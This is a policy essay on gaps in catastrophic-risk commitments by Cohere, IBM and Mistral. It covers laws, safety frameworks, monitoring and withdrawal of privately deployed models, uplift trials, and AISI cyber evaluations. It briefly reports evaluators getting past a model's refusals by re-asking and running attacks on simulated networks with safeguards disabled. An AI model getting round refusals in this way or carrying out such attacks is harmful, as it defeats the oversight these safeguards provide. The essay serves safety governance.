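Large 4's estimated compute is about a sixth of the American threshold. Mistral's cluster would have to run at the same rate for almost a year to reach that threshold. A far larger cluster could reach it much sooner, and Mistral is buying more processors.

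Mistral and Cohere are both getting closer to the revenue threshold. The Decoder's *Microsoft and Mistral strike multi-billion-dollar deal to build AI infrastructure across Europe* puts Mistral's annual run rate above $400 million. Cohere reported growth of 165% in the year to September 2026, so its recurring revenue would have passed $500 million if it started from at least $189 million. But the laws count revenue over a whole calendar year, so a high run rate in September is not enough. A company that meets only the revenue test, as IBM does, is not covered.

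Whether Illinois' SB 315 applies depends on the same two numbers. If its thresholds match California's, it would cover none of the three companies. It would cover Large 4 only if its compute threshold were about a sixth of California's.

Neither California nor New York limits its law to models that the developer hosts. California's SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a model available to others for copying or modification, which covers private delivery as well as public downloads. In either case, a developer above the thresholds would have to publish its framework and its report on the model, which it can do without seeing any prompts.

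California's SB 53 does not require developers to monitor their customers. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. As in Europe, developers only have to report incidents they know about. California partly makes up for this by letting members of the public report incidents to the state, so a bank employee who saw a colleague misuse a covered model could report it directly.

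SB 53 also gives the state no power to recall a model. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Even that requirement would have covered only models the developer controlled, so a copy on a bank's own server could have kept running.

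## Do these arrangements leave a gap in catastrophic-risk commitments?

The American state laws don't currently cover Cohere, IBM or Mistral, and Mistral is probably the only one of the three with a model that falls under the EU's strictest duties. Most of their commitments on catastrophic risk are therefore voluntary.

Developers disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organisation SaferAI, quotes OpenAI's definition of severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It quotes xAI's threshold as more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A password stealer used against one bank's customers would normally fall below both thresholds, but an epidemic or a long national power cut could exceed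 them.

### Three gaps

A developer's commitments can fail to cover such an event in three ways. The developer may have no threshold that would stop it delivering a dangerous model. Nobody may have a duty to watch for severe misuse after delivery. Or someone may discover misuse that nobody has the means to stop. The table shows whether what the companies have published leaves any of these gaps.

| Product | Threshold that would stop delivery | Duty to watch for severe misuse | Means of stopping it afterwards |
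|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, own platform | None | Cohere, where it can see use | Cohere can revoke access |
| Cohere, closed private model | None | Left to the customer | Contract only, unless Cohere adds a lock |
| IBM, Granite open weights | None | Nobody | None |
| Mistral, private model | None published | Mistral, from outside sources, if the model is a systemic-risk model | Contract only, unless Mistral adds a lock |
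| Mistral, open weights | None published | The same | None |

The missing thresholds are partly the developers' choice. METR compared twelve frameworks and found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting a deployment in eight. It also found that all except Cohere's cover biological or chemical weapons. The SaferAI study lists Mistral among six companies that signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework. Mistral may have given one to the EU's AI Office, in which case outsiders cannot tell whether it contains thresholds.

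Cohere promises to make private customers aware of their monitoring duties, but that promise does not itself bind those customers, and few banks would think to check whether an employee is researching a toxin. Developers that host their models are also weak at monitoring. In the SaferAI study, nine of twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring for new kinds of risk after release.

Few developers have a firm plan for withdrawing a model that is already in use. OpenAI commits to halting further development at its critical threshold, but according to the SaferAI study it does not say what would happen to models already deployed. Anthropic mentions withdrawal as a last resort. Both companies could withdraw a model from their own servers, but a developer whose model runs on customers' infrastructure without a technical lock could only ask those customers to cooperate.

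The missing threshold is the most serious gap for a model that the developer cannot get back. The lack of monitoring would matter much less if the developer had tested the model well and found it far below a dangerous level. Monitoring alone is more useful than an off-switch alone, because the developer can still warn other customers and the police, whereas nobody would know when to use the off-switch. With open weights there is no off-switch and very little monitoring, so safety depends almost entirely on the decision to publish.

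### Cohere's case against catastrophic-risk thresholds

Of the three companies, only Cohere has argued in detail for doing without such thresholds. It says a model's danger depends on who can use it, what data it is connected to and what it is for. The bank's assistant serves employees whom the bank can identify, who have agreed to rules on using company systems and who could lose their jobs for breaking them. Cohere therefore rates malware and other malicious use as unlikely inside companies. It could add that someone planning an attack has little reason to use a model at work under their own login when they can download an open-weight model at home.

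Cohere's second argument is that studies of catastrophic misuse are immature and often don't explain clearly how a model's abilities would lead to real harm. It says research on biological risk has looked at access to information but neglected the other steps an attacker must complete, and has not systematically compared language models with the internet. If an attacker could have found the same information through a search engine, the model made no difference, and withholding the model would only have deprived honest customers.

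The thresholds other companies have published give this argument some support. The SaferAI study found that many of them use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying their thresholds. A company that adopted a vague threshold to satisfy critics might be no safer than Cohere, which concentrates on harms it can measure, such as discriminatory summaries of job applications.

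Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Aidan Gomez called the risks of AI real. He wanted the public and governments to find the solutions in consultation with industry, instead of leaving them to a few companies in Silicon Valley. That is a reasonable view of who should set the limits. But no government has yet set one that clearly applies to Cohere, so for now the limits have to come from the company's own framework.

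### What a low chance per customer adds up to

Cohere rates the likelihood of misuse "in enterprise contexts" but gives no number and does not add the risk up across its customers. A simple model shows why the total matters. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

*n × a × u*

where *n* is the number of customers, *a* the yearly chance that someone at a given customer seriously tries to use the model for a catastrophic attack, and *u* the chance that the model's help turns a failed attempt into a successful one.

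Suppose *a* is one in a thousand, which most people would call low. With 300 customers, the chance of at least one attempt in a year is 26%. If *u* is 1%, the model would cause a catastrophe about once every 330 years. After another twentyfold increase in customers, to 6,000, it would cause one about every 17 years. These numbers are invented, and the true values could be far smaller. But people could describe any of these risks as "low", and the difference between them matters a great deal for an event that kills thousands of people.

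A company's internal controls reduce *a* but don't affect *u*, which depends on what the model can do and on the user's skill. If *u* is practically zero, Cohere is right that its models need no catastrophic-risk threshold. Cohere could find out by testing its own copy of the model before launch, but it currently tests only for regressions at that stage.

Cohere also asks for less evidence about safeguards than about dangers. It cites a large body of research to support its high rating for discrimination. For its low rating of malicious use, it cites the controls that companies "typically" have, but gives no data on how many customers have them or how often they work. Anyone who won't assume that a model is dangerous without good evidence should apply the same standard to the assumption that customers' controls will hold.

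The context can also change after delivery. A customer might connect the assistant to laboratory equipment or sell the division that runs it, so a rating that was accurate at delivery could be wrong a year later. Cohere's own list of deployment risks includes unexpected patterns of use.

Someone who steals the weights escapes the customer's controls. Each private copy is another target for theft. If 300 customers held unlocked copies and each had a 1% chance of losing one in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 95%. Encrypted weights and attested hardware would reduce that risk, and some customers would guard the weights better than others.

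A banner above Cohere's announcement of its safety framework describes Command A+ as the company's most powerful language model yet and as "available open-source". Anyone can therefore get the model without stealing it and run it at home, with no employer, login or acceptable-use rules. The argument from company controls, whatever its merits, cannot apply to such a model. Cohere would need a separate assessment for open release, and its framework doesn't contain one.

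### Comparing models with the internet

Researchers have since made the comparison with the internet that Cohere said was missing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

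The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

The models seem to have helped a little with individual tasks. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the group with models generally got further through each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with a model were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong answers about genetic sequences and which materials to order.

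This is good evidence that a mid-2025 chatbot could not turn a beginner into a capable virologist, but weaker evidence that the models gave no help at all. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

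*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a very different result for work done on a computer. Beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet, and they beat experts with only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The two findings are compatible, because a model can explain a procedure well to someone who still lacks the practical skill to carry it out.

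Cohere's complaint was fair in early 2025, but half of it is now out of date because both studies compare models with the internet. The other half still holds because neither study follows an attacker from the first idea to the final harm.

Neither study settles the question for a private deployment. The participants in the trial were beginners, whereas a drug company employs trained biologists who have access to a laboratory. These biologists are probably much less likely than the average person to want to do harm, but much more able to use good advice. In the formula, the company setting lowers *a* but may raise *u*. The trial also didn't include a model from Cohere, IBM or Mistral, so none of these companies can cite it as a test of its own product.

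### Are the models capable enough for this to matter now?

The evidence is clearest for cyberattacks, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models are behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released during most of 2025.

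AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also had them attack a set of simulated networks from start to finish. Attacking the best known of these networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks | Simulated networks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
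| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. A full attempt on a simulated network was also cheap, at an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, the simulated networks had no active defenders, which makes them easier targets than a well-run company's network.

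Other measurements point to a similar lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, a newer model, six to seven months behind on an index compiled by Epoch AI. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not block the work.

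Meanwhile the best closed models have moved further ahead. On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that was hardened against attack and had no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429 and $168 respectively, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI still considers the result a conservative estimate of the models' abilities.

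OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model with similar skills would arrive between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match the latest jumps. A private copy delivered today may still be running in 2029, so its developer has to plan beyond the next few months.

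Much less is known about biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that leading models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, and estimates the general lag of open models at four to eight months. AISI warns against applying its cyber estimate to other fields. The Hong trial also shows that good answers do not always lead to success in the lab.

None of these results can be applied to models from Cohere, IBM or Mistral. Mistral Large 4 has its own cyber scores, which are high enough that the question of a threshold matters now. AISI's comparison of open-weight models doesn't include Cohere's Command or IBM's Granite. The smaller Granite models are probably far from the level of GLM-5.2, but size is a much less reliable guide than a test. If Cohere tested Command A+ and found it well behind the public models, it would have a much better defence of its framework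 than the one it published.

### How outside assessors rate the frameworks

The SaferAI study gives Cohere's framework an overall score of 8%, the lowest of the twelve. Its assessors scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Area | Cohere | Median of twelve | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32%, OpenAI |
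| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28%, OpenAI |
| Treating risks | 12% | 21% | 41%, Anthropic |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49%, Anthropic |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34%, Anthropic |

Cohere scored zero for the rigour of its capability evaluations, the tests that would show how large *u* is. It did best of all twelve at explaining how it prioritises risks, because it rates both the likelihood and the severity of each harm. The assessors noted that Cohere gives reasons for leaving out nuclear risks and autonomous AI, but they gave those reasons a low score.

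The 8% is a score for Cohere's written framework, not an estimate of how dangerous its models are. The assessors looked for commitments on catastrophic risk, which Cohere had decided not to make, so a low score was almost certain. They assessed what each company had written down and could not check whether it kept its promises. A company with careful staff and a short framework would therefore score lower than one that ignored its own detailed framework.

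Assessors also reach quite different results. The SaferAI study gives Meta 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, while another group, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20% because it considers more than the frameworks. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. METR's comparison involves less judgement because it records only whether each element is present. METR also found no capability thresholds or halting conditions in Cohere's framework, so this finding, the most important one here, doesn't depend on SaferAI's scoring.

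Even the best frameworks need changes before others copy them. None of the twelve companies sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. A private seller cannot tighten the safeguards on a customer's server later, so it needs such a standard more than a hosted developer does.

### Thresholds for each form of access

One remedy is to set a different limit for each form of access to a model. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) propose that developers test what a model can do under each form of access, assess who would receive it, and commit in advance to rules for granting and revoking access. Developers would record their decisions in a grid, with rows for groups of users, from governments to the general public, and columns for forms of access, from a chat window to downloadable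 weights. Each cell would show whether the evidence supports access, counts against it, or is still too limited to decide.

Kembery and Reed's grid has no column for private deployment. It would need at least two, one for a copy with a technical lock and one for a copy without, as well as a row for companies under contract. They also don't say how capable a model must be before a cell changes, because they propose a procedure and leave the developer to set the limits.

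The earlier safety-margin formula can supply those limits. With the same invented figures and a threshold of 60% on the test of attack skills, the highest acceptable score on the day of release would be just under:

- 56% for a hosted model
- 46% for a private copy with a key that expires every 90 days
- 14% for a private copy that a customer keeps for three years without an expiry date

No score would be low enough to allow the release of open weights unless the developer could show that better tools eventually stop making the model more capable. The bank could still have a strong model if it accepted an expiring key, so this kind of threshold restricts customers less than a simple ban.

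The main objection, which Cohere would raise, is that the numbers would rest on immature tests. A developer could respond by widening the margin and revising it as the tests improve. Testing also costs money, which is a heavier burden for Cohere than for OpenAI. But one test covers every customer who receives the same weights, so its cost can be spread across them whatever the price. For example, a hypothetical $1.5 million test would add $5,000 to each of 300 customers' contracts.

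Commercial pressure may be harder to deal with. Kembery and Reed observe that a form of access can attract more paying customers while also helping malicious users. A company that earns most of its money from private deployment has a strong reason to conclude that it is safe. An outside reviewer should therefore see the test results, and the developer should set the limits before it knows how its new model scores.

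### Vetting customers and reporting incidents

A developer with a few hundred customers can check each one before delivering the model. It could ask who administers the server, whether a separate team reads the alerts, and how the customer would stop somebody copying the weights. The large bank would probably pass, but the company of 20 people, where one technician holds every password, might have to use a hosted version instead.

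Vetting mostly tests whether an organisation is competent and honest. It does little about individual employees, and the marketing company that planned to write fake reviews might pass easily. Developers would also have to repeat the checks when a customer changed owner or opened its assistant to the public. If each developer decided privately whom to trust, small firms and customers in unpopular countries could lose access with no appeal. Kembery and Reed criticise OpenAI's framework of the time for restricting dangerous models to trusted parties without defining who counts as trusted. Published criteria and a right to an independent review would help with both the missing definition and the lack of appeal.

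A duty to report incidents would address the lack of monitoring more directly. The duties in the EU Code and Mistral's contracts mostly begin after serious harm. For catastrophic risk that is too late, so customers should also report serious attempts that failed. If the bank reported that an employee had got detailed advice on spreading a toxin, the developer could warn its other customers about the prompt that worked.

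The report could contain the prompt and the reply, with the employee's name and the bank's data removed. Some customers would still refuse, particularly in defence, where a prompt can reveal a secret. Those customers could report instead to a government body with the right clearances, which would pass only the technical fault on to the developer. Customers may also hide incidents if they expect to lose their licence for reporting one, so a developer could promise not to punish those who report promptly and cooperate. A reporting duty would still not address misuse that nobody notices, or open weights.

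### Keeping the most dangerous models on hosted servers

The strictest remedy is to supply models above a certain capability level only through servers that the developer or a professional host controls. This would keep both monitoring and withdrawal possible for the models where they matter most. An encrypted instance would not be enough, because it allows withdrawal but not monitoring.

How much safety a developer gains by keeping a model on its own servers depends on how quickly others catch up. If an open-weight model reached the same level six months later, the restriction would have delayed wider access to those capabilities by six months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have comparable tools. That time may be especially valuable now. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert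 (2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialise, and cites a report that the people responding to them were strained.

Once a public model had caught up, a developer would reasonably want to lift the restriction. It could start with private customers who have locked copies and keep a fixed limit for open weights, because companies' standards can all weaken if each measures its risk against its competitors, as the SaferAI study warns.

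Many of Cohere's customers would object to hosted-only release on principle, because a foreign government could cut off their access. The US order that took Claude Fable 5 off Bedrock in June is an example. According to Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic began restoring access only on 1 July. A German hospital that relied on one of these models would have lost it for almost three weeks. Frosst told Observer that the order had made a long-standing risk tangible, and Cohere's chief AI officer reported a surge of enquiries from companies and governments.

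The objection is more to a single foreign gatekeeper than to hosting itself. A developer could license its strongest model to hosts in several countries, each running its own copy under the same monitoring rules. Schwarz's plan to offer Cohere's models on its Stackit cloud would suit this arrangement, since a German ministry could then rely on a German host under German law. Thieves could steal the weights from more places than with a single host, but from far fewer than 300. The ministry would also have to let the host examine its traffic, at least automatically, and would lose significant privacy compared with using its own server.

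Classified work is the hardest case, because a defence ministry may be unable to send prompts to any outside host and may also want the models with the strongest attack skills. One option is for the developer's security-cleared staff to help run the safeguards on a government deployment, as OpenAI's staff do under its agreement with the Department of War. A large developer can do this for a few governments, but Cohere would find it much harder to provide cleared staff for every ministry that wanted to keep Cohere's model on its own premises.
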